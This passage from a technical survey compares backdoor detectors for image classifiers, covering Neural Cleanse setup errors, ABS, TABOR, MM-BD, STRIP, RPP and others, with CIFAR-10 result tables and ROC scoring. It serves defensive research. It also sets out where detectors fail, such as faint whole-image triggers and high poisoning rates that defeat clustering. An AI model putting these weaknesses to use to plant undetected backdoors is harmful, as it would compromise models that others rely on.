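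Ninety norms give a steadier estimate of the spread than ten, but also more chances for error. If the norms were independent and normal, a clean model would have an 88% chance of at least one false flag at the usual threshold, and would get about two on average. CIFAR-10 probably makes this worse, because some pairs of classes are naturally close. Turning a cat into a dog, or an automobile into a truck, should take a smaller mask than turning a frog into a ship. An outlier test over all 90 pairs might therefore flag the cat-dog pairs in a clean model, and one successful test on digits is little evidence that it won't.

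Experimenters who report Neural Cleanse results against one-to-one attacks should therefore state whether they ran the standard or the pairwise search. The standard search was not designed for these attacks, and the pairwise search is in effect a different detector with its own false-alarm rate.

### How implementations differ

The developers of the original code warn that they have seen incorrect configuration lead to poor detection and removal in several cases. Some possible mistakes are visible in the code. A stray comma after the default multiplier of 1.5 makes Python treat it as a tuple instead of a number, so the next calculation fails unless the user supplies a multiplier. The user must also choose the starting value of λ, the number of steps and the number of batches per step.

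Colour scaling can cause a less obvious error. Wang's code blends the trigger into the image on the 0-to-255 colour scale, then converts the image to the scale on which the network was trained. It offers four conversions, but none divides each colour channel by its standard deviation, as many CIFAR-10 training recipes do. On the scale those recipes use, white is about 2. If the user picks the option that runs from −1 to 1, clean images still reach the model unchanged, because the code converts them one way and then back again. The pattern, however, can get no brighter than a light grey of about 185. A search for a white square could therefore produce only a grey one, and checking the model's clean accuracy would not reveal the problem.

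Later papers often modify the method. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), a paper on backdoors that stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model, lists its Neural Cleanse settings in full. It fixes the weight of the mask norm at 0.02 and adds a smoothness term, weighted at 0.001, that penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. The search runs for at most 300 iterations per class and stops early if the model's average confidence in the class reaches 0.99.

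Each of these changes can alter the ten norms. The fixed weight lets classes finish at different success rates. The smoothness term favours a solid block over scattered pixels, which suits a patch trigger but penalises a pattern with many edges. The stopping rule may matter most, because the original search starts shrinking the mask at 99% success, whereas this version stops at 0.99 confidence and so may report the first adequate mask instead of the smallest one.

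Jin and colleagues also score each class by the average mask value instead of the sum. This doesn't change the index, because all ten norms are divided by the same 1,024, but using the average in the penalty would make the penalty 1,024 times smaller. For a mask of norm 50, a weight of 0.02 adds 1.0 to the loss when applied to the sum and about 0.001 when applied to the average. Their formula uses the norm, which is the sum, but anyone reimplementing the method from the description could easily use the average in both places.

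*DF-LoGiT* (2026), a paper about backdoors in vision transformers, describes its run as strictly following the standard setting, but it too fixes λ, at 0.01, and stops after 300 iterations. To save time, it searches only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, always including the true target, which a real defender wouldn't know. Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong classes in this test. The attack may well be the reason, but because λ was fixed, it's unclear whether the original schedule would have done better. The effect of a given λ also depends on image size. At λ = 0.01, a fully opaque mask adds 10 to the loss on a CIFAR-10 image and 502 on a 224-by-224 photograph.

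*TARE* (2026), which examines how to measure the accuracy that models lose when defences are applied, shows that a short search can still use a schedule for λ. It runs 300 steps for each of ten classes and raises or lowers λ depending on whether the trigger already works.

| Version | Weight of the mask norm | Length of each search | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Adjusted to keep success above 99% | Until the search converges | None |
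| *TARE* | Adjusted during the search | 300 steps | None stated |
| *DF-LoGiT* | Fixed at 0.01 | 300 iterations | 100 of 1,000 classes |
| Jin and colleagues | Fixed at 0.02 | Up to 300 iterations, or until confidence reaches 0.99 | Smoothness term |

Even "300 steps" is ambiguous. In the original code, one step covers several batches of images and updates the trigger after each batch, so 300 steps may involve many more updates than 300 single-batch iterations. An experimenter who reports a low anomaly index from a rewritten version should first show that it finds an ordinary BadNets patch in the same network, because the low index could otherwise come from either a strong attack or a broken detector.

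### Dense, faint triggers

A faint trigger can have a large mask norm, as the whole-image blends showed. A trigger that covers all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image at an opacity of 0.05 changes no colour value by more than 13 of the 255 levels, but its norm is 51, compared with 9 for an opaque 3-by-3 patch. In the worked example, a norm of 51 would be typical of an ordinary class.

Minimising the sum of opacities also tends to switch most pixels off and concentrate the trigger in a few strong ones. Lowering one pixel's opacity from 0.05 to 0 reduces the sum by as much as lowering another's from 1 to 0.95, so a faint pixel that contributes little to the result isn't worth keeping. If the backdoor responds only to the whole faint pattern, a concentrated mask won't activate it, and the search finds a natural trigger for the target class, as it does for every other class.

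Measuring mask size by the L2 norm, which Wang's code can penalise as an option, would reverse the ranking. By that measure, the faint whole-image trigger has a size of 1.6 and the opaque patch has a size of 3. But the option would also let the search find faint, dense triggers for ordinary classes, and universal adversarial perturbations show that such patterns exist in clean networks. The norms of the other nine classes would therefore shrink too, and the backdoored class might not stand out any better.

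Some large triggers remain detectable because the model also responds to a small part of them. On PubFig, the search needed only 30% of the attacker's mask. Whether a whole-image trigger escapes detection depends on what the network has learned from it. The trigger's own norm gives only an upper limit on the norm of the smallest trigger that works.

*Checkerboard* reports an anomaly index of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 model with a faint trigger spread over the entire image, and 1.12 on ImageNet-100. The paper attributes both results to the mask norm's bias towards sparse, local triggers. The scores fit that explanation but don't test it, since they don't show how large the target class's mask was or whether it was the smallest of the ten. The 0.96 is also lower than the 1.32 of the clean CIFAR-10 model mentioned earlier, so if the two runs are comparable, any threshold low enough to flag the backdoored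 model would also flag the clean one.

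## Running the detectors that Neural Cleanse is compared with

Neural Cleanse is suited to small, opaque patches, so researchers designed many later detectors for faint, additive or warped triggers. Results tables often list these detectors together, although some inspect a finished model and others inspect individual images. One needs no clean images, and another needs hundreds of trained models.

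### Searching for a trigger in the image

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), the 2019 detector by Liu, Lee and colleagues, starts by testing individual neurons. For a clean image, it varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in the layer at their normal values, and records how the output for each class changes. A neuron is suspicious if raising its activation makes the model favour one class, such as "airplane", whatever the picture shows. ABS keeps the ten most suspicious neurons, according to Qiu and colleagues.

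It then looks for a trigger that excites each of these neurons. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists three goals for this search, which amount to minimising

−(activation of the suspect neuron) + w₁·(change in the layer's other neurons) + w₂·(size of the trigger)

where w₁ and w₂ set the balance. The released code flags the model if a recovered trigger works on more than 88% of images. This threshold is fixed, so ABS doesn't depend on one class standing out from the other nine, as Neural Cleanse does.

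Liu, Lee and colleagues supplied one clean image per class, or ten for CIFAR-10. If the code measures success on only those ten images, the rate can change only in steps of 10 percentage points, so meeting the threshold requires success on at least nine of them.

ABS assumes that very few neurons control the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) gives a strict version of this assumption, in which a single neuron must be able to activate the target class and each class may have only one trigger. Under that version, a trigger spread over the image can easily evade ABS. Qiu and colleagues describe the assumption more loosely, as one neuron or a group of neurons.

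Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, kept the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but changed what the search rewards. They ran the plain search on traffic-sign classifiers and found that its false triggers were often scattered, very large or on top of the sign itself. Some correct triggers also came out larger than the real ones. They added four penalties:

- a size penalty on the mask and on any colours left outside it;
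- a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring values;
- the model's loss on the true class after the masked pixels are blanked out, which is high if the mask hides the object;
- the model's loss on the target class when it receives the trigger alone, which is high if the trigger doesn't work without the rest of the picture.

TABOR also replaces the mask norm with a quality score before testing for outliers. For a d-by-d image, the score is

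A = log(N/d²) + log(s/(d(d − 1))) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

N is the number of pixels in the trigger and s is the number of borders between trigger and non-trigger pixels. The three accuracies measure how often the trigger works (a₁), how often the model recognises the object once the trigger is cropped out (a₂) and how often the most important pixels alone produce the target class (a₃). A low score suggests a planted trigger.

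Suppose all three accuracies are 100% on CIFAR-10. A 3-by-3 block away from the edges has 12 borders and scores −9.1, while nine isolated pixels have 36 borders and score −8.1. Neural Cleanse would give both a norm of 9. The same block in a corner has only six borders and scores −9.8, so the formula favours corners even without a rule about position.

That preference matches TABOR's stated scope. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner, and excluded irregular triggers such as watermarks. Testing TABOR on a Trojan watermark or a whole-image blend in a CIFAR-10 comparison therefore goes beyond what it was designed for. The score also counts a pixel only if its opacity times its colour is above zero, so on a scale where black is 0, it counts no pixels in a perfectly black patch.

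PT-RED searches for a fixed change v to the image, without using a mask. For a source class and a target class t, it minimises the sum of ℓ(t, f(x + v)) over clean images from the source class while keeping v small. The detection statistic is the length of v. Like the pairwise version of Neural Cleanse, it needs 90 searches on CIFAR-10.

This method suits triggers for which v is short. Measured in brightness levels, v has a length of 130 for the 1-pixel trigger (75 levels in each of three colour channels) and at most 166 for a chessboard of 3 levels. For a 3-by-3 patch that shifts each of its 27 colour values by 100 levels, the length is 520. An additive search can reproduce a white 3-by-3 patch exactly, because adding 255 to each colour value and clipping the result always gives white, but v then has a length of 1,325. No single addition reproduces a patch of mixed colours on every image.

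### Searching inside the network

A warp such as WaNet's is not a fixed pattern or a fixed addition to the image. Several detectors therefore look for regularities in the network's internal features, which are the numbers its later layers compute from the image.

FeatureRE (2022) splits the model into a front part A, which computes features, and a back part B, which turns them into a class. It learns an image-to-image network that alters the pictures slightly, together with a mask m over the features. The objective is to make

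ℓ(t, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·τ))

small, where τ holds the average features of the altered images. This is the familiar trigger formula applied to features instead of pixels. Further constraints keep the alteration and the mask small and require the masked features to be nearly the same for every altered image. FeatureRE thus assumes that a trigger which looks different in each picture still drives a few features to constant values.

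UNICORN (2023) instead learns the space in which to place a patch:

x′ = ψ((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ)

The network φ converts the image into another representation and ψ converts it back. If both leave their input unchanged, the formula reduces to that of Neural Cleanse. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that UNICORN needs two such networks per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10, and that a search over all pairs of classes for one-to-one attacks might need 180. Yang and colleagues ran UNICORN and judged a model clean if no class had a recovered trigger with a success rate above 90%.

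Li, Wang and colleagues designed their own detector, CEPA, to avoid these extra networks. It gives every clean image x its own small change δ(x), but requires all the changes to have a similar effect inside the network. With f(x) now standing for the features at some internal layer and p_t for the probability of class t, CEPA minimises the average of

−log p_t(x + δ(x)) + λ·‖f(x + δ(x)) − f(x) − μ‖²

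where μ is the average change in the features. The statistic is the spread of the feature changes around μ divided by the length of μ. A backdoor should make this ratio unusually small, because one mechanism produces every misclassification. Ordinary adversarial changes have no reason to agree with one another.

BTI-DBF (2024) first learns a mask that selects the features the model uses for clean images. It trains the mask so that the model classifies clean images correctly from the selected features and badly from the rest. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the selected features stay the same and the rest change as much as possible. If the model assigns most of the altered images to one class, that class is the suspected target.

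This procedure always outputs a class, even for a clean model, so Yang and colleagues had to add a decision rule. Their more sensitive version flags a CIFAR-10 model if the most common class receives over a tenth of the predictions. With ten classes, a model passes only if the predictions are perfectly even, and none of the clean CIFAR-10 models passed. The stricter version uses a threshold of 100%. BTI-DBF's results in such a table therefore depend heavily on a rule that its designers didn't choose.

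### Finding the largest margin without clean images

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, dispensed with both the trigger and the clean images. Their statistic comes from the logits, the raw class scores g that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. For each class c, gradient ascent searches all possible images for the one that maximises

g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)

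This is the margin by which the score for class c exceeds the highest score of any other class. The search starts from 30 images of random noise and keeps the largest margin it finds.

A backdoored target class should have an unusually large margin because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while birds or trucks vary from image to image. During training, the network can overfit to the repeated pattern, which raises the target's logit and lowers those of the other classes.

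Wang, Xiang and colleagues support this with a linear model that classifies every training image by a margin of at least τ. Suppose an attacker adds a pattern v to an image x of class s and relabels it t. Writing w for the weights of each class, the two training conditions are

w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

Adding the inequalities cancels x and leaves w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ. The pattern alone must favour the target by at least twice the margin required of an ordinary image, because it has to offset the evidence for the true class and still leave a margin of τ for the target. However, this argument compares only lower bounds, so an ordinary class could still have a larger maximum margin.

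To reach a verdict, the detector sets aside the largest of the ten margins, r, and fits a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, to the other nine. If H₀(r) is the share of that distribution below r, the p-value is

1 − H₀(r)⁹

The power of nine accounts for r being the largest of several values. A p-value below 0.05 requires r to be above the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution, which is far stricter for a single class than Neural Cleanse's cut-off of two deviations. But on a clean model the fit always uses the nine smallest values, so it probably understates how large the tenth can be. MM-BD could then flag more than the nominal 5% of clean models. In the original tests, it flagged 4 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models.

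The method also needs a strongly learned backdoor. Against a clean-label attack, it detected one of ten models when the attack success rate was 11% and all ten when the rate was 94%. The paper gives the poisoning rate of the strongest version as 25%, which must be a share of the target class.

MM-BD is fast because it doesn't process a set of photographs. On one graphics card, it took 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 50 for ABS, 58 for TABOR, 308 for Neural Cleanse and 343 for PT-RED. TABOR adds penalties to the Neural Cleanse search yet finished in about a fifth of the time, so these times depend on settings such as the number of steps as well as on the method.

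### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

Some classes have large margins simply because they are easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues proposed class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), an add-on to existing detectors, in December 2025 to remove this source of confusion.

They explain it with a linear classifier that scores an image vector y for class k as w_k·y. They assume that an ordinary class's weights are a sum of its own training images, each multiplied by a non-negative number. The target class's weights also contain a multiple of a triggered image b. For each class, a simple detector could find the highest score that any vector of length 1 achieves, which equals the length of w_k.

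Suppose the weights for "ship" have length 10. The weights for "airplane", the target, consist of a part of length 6 from real airplanes and a part of length 4 from the trigger, at right angles to each other. Their length is √(36 + 16), or about 7.2, so the detector would suspect "ship". If only vectors at right angles to each class's own training images are allowed, nothing remains of the ship weights, and the highest score for "ship" is 0. The trigger part of the airplane weights remains, so the highest score for "airplane" is 4.

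This exact version needs two conditions that CIFAR-10 pixels don't satisfy. Each class has 5,000 training images, but an image vector has only 3,073 dimensions, counting the constant that Yang and colleagues append, so the clean airplanes would normally span the whole space and leave no direction for the trigger. The assumption about the weights is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues say it holds for multi-class perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, but the standard training rule also subtracts a misclassified image from the weights of the wrongly predicted class. An ordinary class's weights therefore include contributions from other classes' images, and its score wouldn't fall to zero.

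The practical version is less strict and works on features from the network's last convolutional layer. It uses ten clean images per class and has two steps:

1. For each class, learn a mask over the features so that the masked features are enough to recognise the class and the remaining ones are not. This is similar to the first step of BTI-DBF, but with a separate mask for every class.
2. During the detector's search, compute the cosine similarity between the features of the candidate image and the masked features of each clean image from the class. Set negative similarities to zero, take the average and add it to the loss as a penalty, C.

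For MM-BD, the search then minimises −(margin of class t) + λ·C, with λ set to 400 because margins are much larger than similarities. For Neural Cleanse, the same penalty applies to the clean images carrying the candidate trigger, with λ set to 0.01, and detection is still based on the mask norm.

CSO therefore assumes that the trigger's features differ from those of the target class. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring how similar images were to clean target-class images in a late layer. For BadNets, triggered images from other classes had a similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.56 between clean images of the target class. For Bpp, the figures were 0.63 and 0.73, so penalizing the class's ordinary features will also suppress much of that trigger.

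Adding CSO also means that MM-BD needs clean images, which it doesn't need on its own. Five per class worked nearly as well as ten, but with one per class, 30% of the tests on clean models gave a false positive. The experiments took these images from the training set, which a real defender in this setting wouldn't have.

### Training a classifier on other models

Universal Litmus Patterns, the 2019 method of Kolouri and colleagues, treats detection as ordinary supervised learning in which each example is a whole network. The patterns z₁ to z_M are artificial images. The detector feeds them to a model f_n, joins the resulting logits into one list and passes it to a small classifier h. Training adjusts the patterns and the classifier together to minimise

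Σ ℓ(h(f_n(z₁), …, f_n(z_M)), c_n) + λ·Σ R(z_m)

where c_n records whether model n has a backdoor and R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With ten patterns on CIFAR-10, h receives 100 numbers.

Inspecting a new model takes only a few forward passes and no clean photographs, but preparing the detector takes a lot of computation. Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,000 CIFAR-10 models, half of them backdoored, and used 800 to train the detector and 200 to test it. The test models had different triggers from the training models, but all the triggers were 5-by-5 patches in a corner. Good results therefore show that the detector can recognise new patches, but are little evidence that it can detect warps or whole-image blends.

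MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) follows the same plan. It trains "shadow" models with a broad range of randomly drawn triggers and optimises its query images together with the classifier. Wang, Xiang and colleagues report that a detector of this kind, which they call META, takes 32 hours on CIFAR-10. Their table lists 10,000 clean images per class for META, but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class, so this must be the total.

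These methods output a score for the model and usually don't identify the target class. Yang et al. and Wang, Xiang et al. count a detection as successful only if the detector also identifies the correct target class, so a detector that only classifies models as clean or backdoored can't meet their criterion.

The Litmus Patterns paper also includes a baseline called "Neural-Cleanse" that differs from the original Neural Cleanse. It assumes the defender knows the trigger's size, leaves out the mask norm and scores each model by the loss of the most successful pair of classes. Its results shouldn't appear in a table as results for the original method.

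### Finding poisoned images in a training set

Sample detectors start from the data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect dataset without any trusted images. They record the last hidden layer's activations for each image and group them by label. They then reduce each label's activations to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

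Because k-means always returns two clusters, the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues offer three tests:

- Retrain without the suspect cluster and classify its images with the new model. The cluster is poisoned if more of them go to some other single class than to their own label.
- Compare sizes. Clean classes tended to split about evenly, whereas poisoned images formed a smaller cluster.
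- Calculate the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. A score above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 suggests poisoning.

"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" tests its method on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, but not on CIFAR-10. High poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 can defeat the size test, which splits each class into two clusters and treats an unusually small one as poisoned. If an attacker relabels 5,000 images as "airplane", the class contains equal numbers of real and poisoned airplanes, so it looks like a clean class that split evenly. With 10,000 relabelled images, the smaller cluster contains the real airplanes, so the test can flag the wrong images.

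Retraining has a different weakness. Suppose clustering finds 450 of the 500 images that were poisoned with an opaque patch. Yang and colleagues' experiments show that the 50 it missed are enough to plant the backdoor again. The new model would then label the 450 removed images "airplane", and the test would wrongly classify them as legitimate.

Spectral Signatures (2018) uses the same kind of internal features but replaces clustering with a score for each image. For the images under one label, let R(x) be the features of image x, R̄ their average and v the direction in which the features vary most. The score is

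((R(x) − R̄)·v)²

Poisoned images should lie far from the average along v, because the trigger shifts them all the same way. The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes 1.5 times that number from every class, starting with the highest scores. With a limit of 500, the defender removes 750 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 7,500 in total. If only 500 images carry the trigger, at least 7,000 of the removed images are clean.

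Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, criticise such methods for training a backdoored model as usual and relying on its features to separate. The separation can be weak at low poisoning rates, and an attacker can suppress it. Their alternative, confusion training, interferes with learning by training the network simultaneously on batches of images from the suspect dataset, which receive a small weight, and batches of trusted clean images with random labels, which receive a large one.

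The random labels on the trusted images stop the network from learning what frogs and trucks look like. They don't affect the link between the trigger and its target class, because the trusted images contain no triggers. The network therefore gets most clean images wrong but still predicts the attacker's label for most poisoned ones, so an image is suspicious if the prediction matches its label. About one clean CIFAR-10 image in ten would match by chance, so a single match is weak evidence. The method needs 250 to 2,000 trusted images.

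### Testing how stable a prediction is

STRIP checks each input to a deployed model for a trigger. It overlays many different clean images on the input, one at a time, and records the predicted class probabilities p for each mixture. It then computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p·log₂ p, and averages the results. An unusually low average suggests that the input contains a trigger. The average is 0 if a trigger makes the model predict "airplane" with probability 1 for every mixture, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if the model always gives all ten classes equal probability.

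STRIP works only if the trigger is still effective after the overlay. If both pictures have equal weight, an opaque patch is still visible at half strength, but a blend at an opacity of 0.2 falls to 0.1. Qi and colleagues note that STRIP's assumption fails for many triggers that aren't confined to one region. Input-aware triggers can also evade STRIP, since each is made for one particular image.

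RPP (2026), the detector by Lin and colleagues, applies a similar idea to training images but uses random noise instead of other photographs. The defender briefly trains a preliminary model on the suspect dataset. For each image x, RPP adds noise J times (three by default) and calculates

(1/J)·Σ max over classes c of |p_c(x) − p_c(x + noise)|

The score is the average of the largest change in any class's probability. Poisoned images should have low scores because triggers tend to keep working under noise.

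RPP sets its threshold using 100 clean images. By default, it takes the sixth-lowest score among them and flags any training image that scores at or below it. If scores for the clean images in the dataset are distributed like those for the 100, each clean image has a 6 in 101 chance (5.9%) of being falsely flagged. Lin and colleagues prove an upper limit of about 6%.

Their measured false-positive rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% across balanced and imbalanced datasets. The random choice of the 100 clean images would typically shift the rate by only 2.3 percentage points, which is too little to explain the higher figures. One possible reason is that the preliminary model has already trained on the images under inspection. Networks are usually more confident on images they have trained on, which would make predictions on those images steadier and their scores lower than those of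 the 100 clean images.

Lin and colleagues call RPP "certified" because they also derive a condition under which detection is guaranteed:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ·(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change that the trigger makes, σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The model gives a triggered image the target class with probability p, and q is an upper limit on how often it gives that class to a noisy image without the trigger. The term ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's RPP score.

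A defender can't observe ζ, so Lin and colleagues substitute the detection threshold. An image is flagged exactly when its score is no higher than that threshold, so the substitution assumes the result that the certificate should establish, which weakens the guarantee considerably. Their certification tests used only triggers with a length of at least 0.8, whereas on a colour scale from 0 to 1, the 1-pixel trigger has a length of 0.51 and the 3-level chessboard at most 0.65.

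### Rates for images and rates for models

Papers on sample detectors usually report a true-positive rate, which Qi and colleagues define as the share of poisoned images that the method finds. Papers on model detectors report the share of backdoored models that the method finds, so a 90% rate for one type of detector can't be compared directly with a 90% rate for the other.

Suppose 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry an opaque 3-by-3 patch. A sample detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% removes 450 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones. The remaining 50 poisoned images can be enough to backdoor a model trained on the cleaned data, and that model may be as vulnerable as one trained on the original data. By contrast, a model detector with the same true-positive rate lets its user reject nine out of ten backdoored models.

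The comparison can also favour the sample detector, because one that finds only 30% of the poisoned images may still give the defender 150 mislabelled pictures with the same patch, enough to show that someone tampered with the dataset. A false-positive rate of 5% means that a sample detector discards 2,475 clean images, whereas a model detector rejects one clean model in 20. A single table could compare the two kinds of detector only if it reported the same outcome for both, such as the attack success rate of the model that the user finally deploys.

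### Requirements side by side

The clean-image counts come from published CIFAR-10 experiments where available. "Weights" means the defender must be able to compute gradients through the model.

| Detector | Job | Inputs needed | Clean images used | Trigger assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model detection | Weights | 10 per class | A small mask and pattern that work on most images | Verdict, target class, trigger |
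| ABS | Model detection | Weights and activations | 1 per class | Very few neurons control the backdoor | Verdict, target class, trigger |
| TABOR | Model detection | Weights | 10 per class | A compact shape in a corner | Verdict, target class, trigger |
| PT-RED | Model detection | Weights | 100 per class | A small, fixed addition to the image | Verdict, source and target class, added change |
| FeatureRE | Model detection | Weights | A small set | A few internal features become constant | Verdict, target class, image transformation |
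| UNICORN | Model detection | Weights | 10 per class | A patch in some learned representation | Verdict, target class, trigger |
| CEPA | Model detection | Weights | 10 per class | A similar internal change in every image | Verdict, target class, internal pattern |
| BTI-DBF | Model detection | Weights | 250 per class | Trigger features separate from ordinary ones | Target class and trigger generator; a verdict only with an added threshold |
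| MM-BD | Model detection | Weights | None | The model has overfitted to the trigger | Verdict, target class |
| MM-BD with CSO | Model detection | Weights | 10 per class | Overfitting, with trigger features unlike the target class's own | Verdict, target class |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | Model detection | The model's logits and 800 labelled models | None for inspection; a dataset to train the 800 models | Similar to triggers in the labelled models | Score for the model |
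| MNTD | Model detection | The model's outputs and many shadow models | About 10,000 in total | Similar to triggers in the shadow models | Score for the model |
| Activation Clustering | Sample detection | Training set | None | Poisoned images form a separate, usually smaller cluster | Verdict on each training image |
| Spectral Signatures | Sample detection | Training set and a limit on the number of poisoned images | None | Poisoned images stand out along one direction | Verdict on each training image |
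| Confusion training | Sample detection | Training set | 250 to 2,000 in total | The network can learn the trigger without ordinary features | Verdict on each training image |
| STRIP | Sample detection | Model in use and its inputs | A set to overlay | The trigger survives overlays | Verdict on each input |
| RPP | Sample detection | Training set and a model trained on it | 100 in total | The trigger survives random noise | Verdict on each training image |

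## Scoring detectors on clean and backdoored models

A model detector can miss a backdoored model or flag a clean one. A detector that flags every model finds every backdoor, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean models flagged. Measuring both rates requires many clean models as well as backdoored ones, a threshold for flagging a model, and a rule on whether the detector must also identify the target class.

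### Thresholds and ROC curves

Most model detectors compute a score for each model and flag the model if the score passes a threshold. In an invented example, a detector gives five clean models scores of 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3, and five backdoored models scores of 1.6, 2.1, 2.6, 3.4 and 3.8.

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
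| 2.0 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 2.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

An experimenter who sees these scores before choosing a threshold can pick one that gives either perfect detection or no false alarms. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, as Neural Cleanse does with its cut-off of 2. The alternative is to report the results for every threshold with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies.

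The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1.0 means perfect separation, as *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains.

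Kolouri and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.00 for ten of their litmus patterns on 200 held-out CIFAR-10 models, but only 0.59 for their simplified version of Neural Cleanse. The same baseline reached 0.94 on handwritten digits, so a detector that ranks models well on one ten-class dataset can do little better than chance on another.

The AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models. A detector with a perfect AUC still flags every clean model if its threshold is too low, so a user also needs a way to set the threshold. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, on a pool of clean and poisoned models that excludes the model under test. J gives a missed backdoor and a false alarm equal weight, so all three thresholds in the table above tie at 0.6.

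Qi and colleagues define the goal as finding as many poisoned images as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate within a fixed limit. The same rule would suit models, but it requires many clean models. With only ten, the measured false-alarm rate moves in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse to check a 5% limit.

### Results at the lowest workable poisoning rates

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (December 2025) gives the fullest recent comparison on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues trained ten clean models and ten backdoored models per attack, using the lowest poisoning rate that still gave an attack success rate of about 90%. They ran each detector on each model with five random seeds, so every percentage below covers 50 trials. A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the correct target class.

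These are the results for all-to-one attacks. "CSO" marks the paper's proposed add-on, and MLBD is a version of MM-BD that uses a class's raw score instead of its margin.

| Detector | Clean flagged | BadNets | Chessboard | 1-pixel | Blend | WaNet | Input-aware | Label-consistent | Bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 26% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
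| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 74% | 4% | 18% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 46% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 28% | 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | 52% | 38% | 76% | 56% | 34% | 74% | 40% |
| BTI-DBF, threshold 10% | 100% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 32% | 4% | 6% |
| BTI-DBF, threshold 100% | 60% | 12% | 60% | 76% | 48% | 20% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
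| MM-BD | 14% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 76% | 30% | 0% |
| MM-BD with CSO | 4% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 84% | 76% | 36% |
| MLBD with CSO | 4% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 66% | 56% | 32% |

Neural Cleanse did well on the opaque patch and the blended 3-by-3 patch, the triggers its search formula describes, and badly on warps. Its perfect score on the chessboard is more surprising, since that trigger covers every pixel. A small, high-contrast piece of the grid may be enough to activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse's false-alarm rate was 28%, not far from the 21% predicted by the simple calculation for ten independent classes.

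A detection counts only if the detector names the target class, while the false-alarm column counts a flag on any class. Neural Cleanse's 0% against the label-consistent attack therefore means that it never named the right class. It may still have flagged some of those models for the wrong class, as it did with clean models, and a user would then have rejected them.

The same requirement gives a baseline for guessing. A detector that flags every CIFAR-10 model and picks a class at random scores 10%. BTI-DBF with the looser threshold flagged every clean model, as the published method does by design, and its 4% and 6% on the last two attacks are no better than guessing. UNICORN scored 54% on BadNets, while flagging half of all models at random and guessing the class would score only about 5%, so its search does find real triggers. A flag alone is still weak evidence of a backdoor, because UNICORN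 also flags 48% of clean models.

The detectors rank differently on one-to-one attacks. The second number in a cell is for the mixed-label version of the attack, which limits the trigger's effect on other classes.

| Detector | BadNets | Chessboard | 1-pixel | Blend | WaNet | Input-aware | Bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 94% / 48% | 70% / 42% | 78% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
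| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 90% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 96% / 38% | 76% / 74% | 14% | 56% | 8% |
| PT-RED | 10% / 12% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 84% | 90% / 78% | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| PT-RED with CSO | 12% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 92% | 98% / 90% | 10% | 60% | 12% |
| UNICORN | 80% / 56% | 28% / 22% | 80% / 42% | 28% / 22% | 18% | 28% | 54% |
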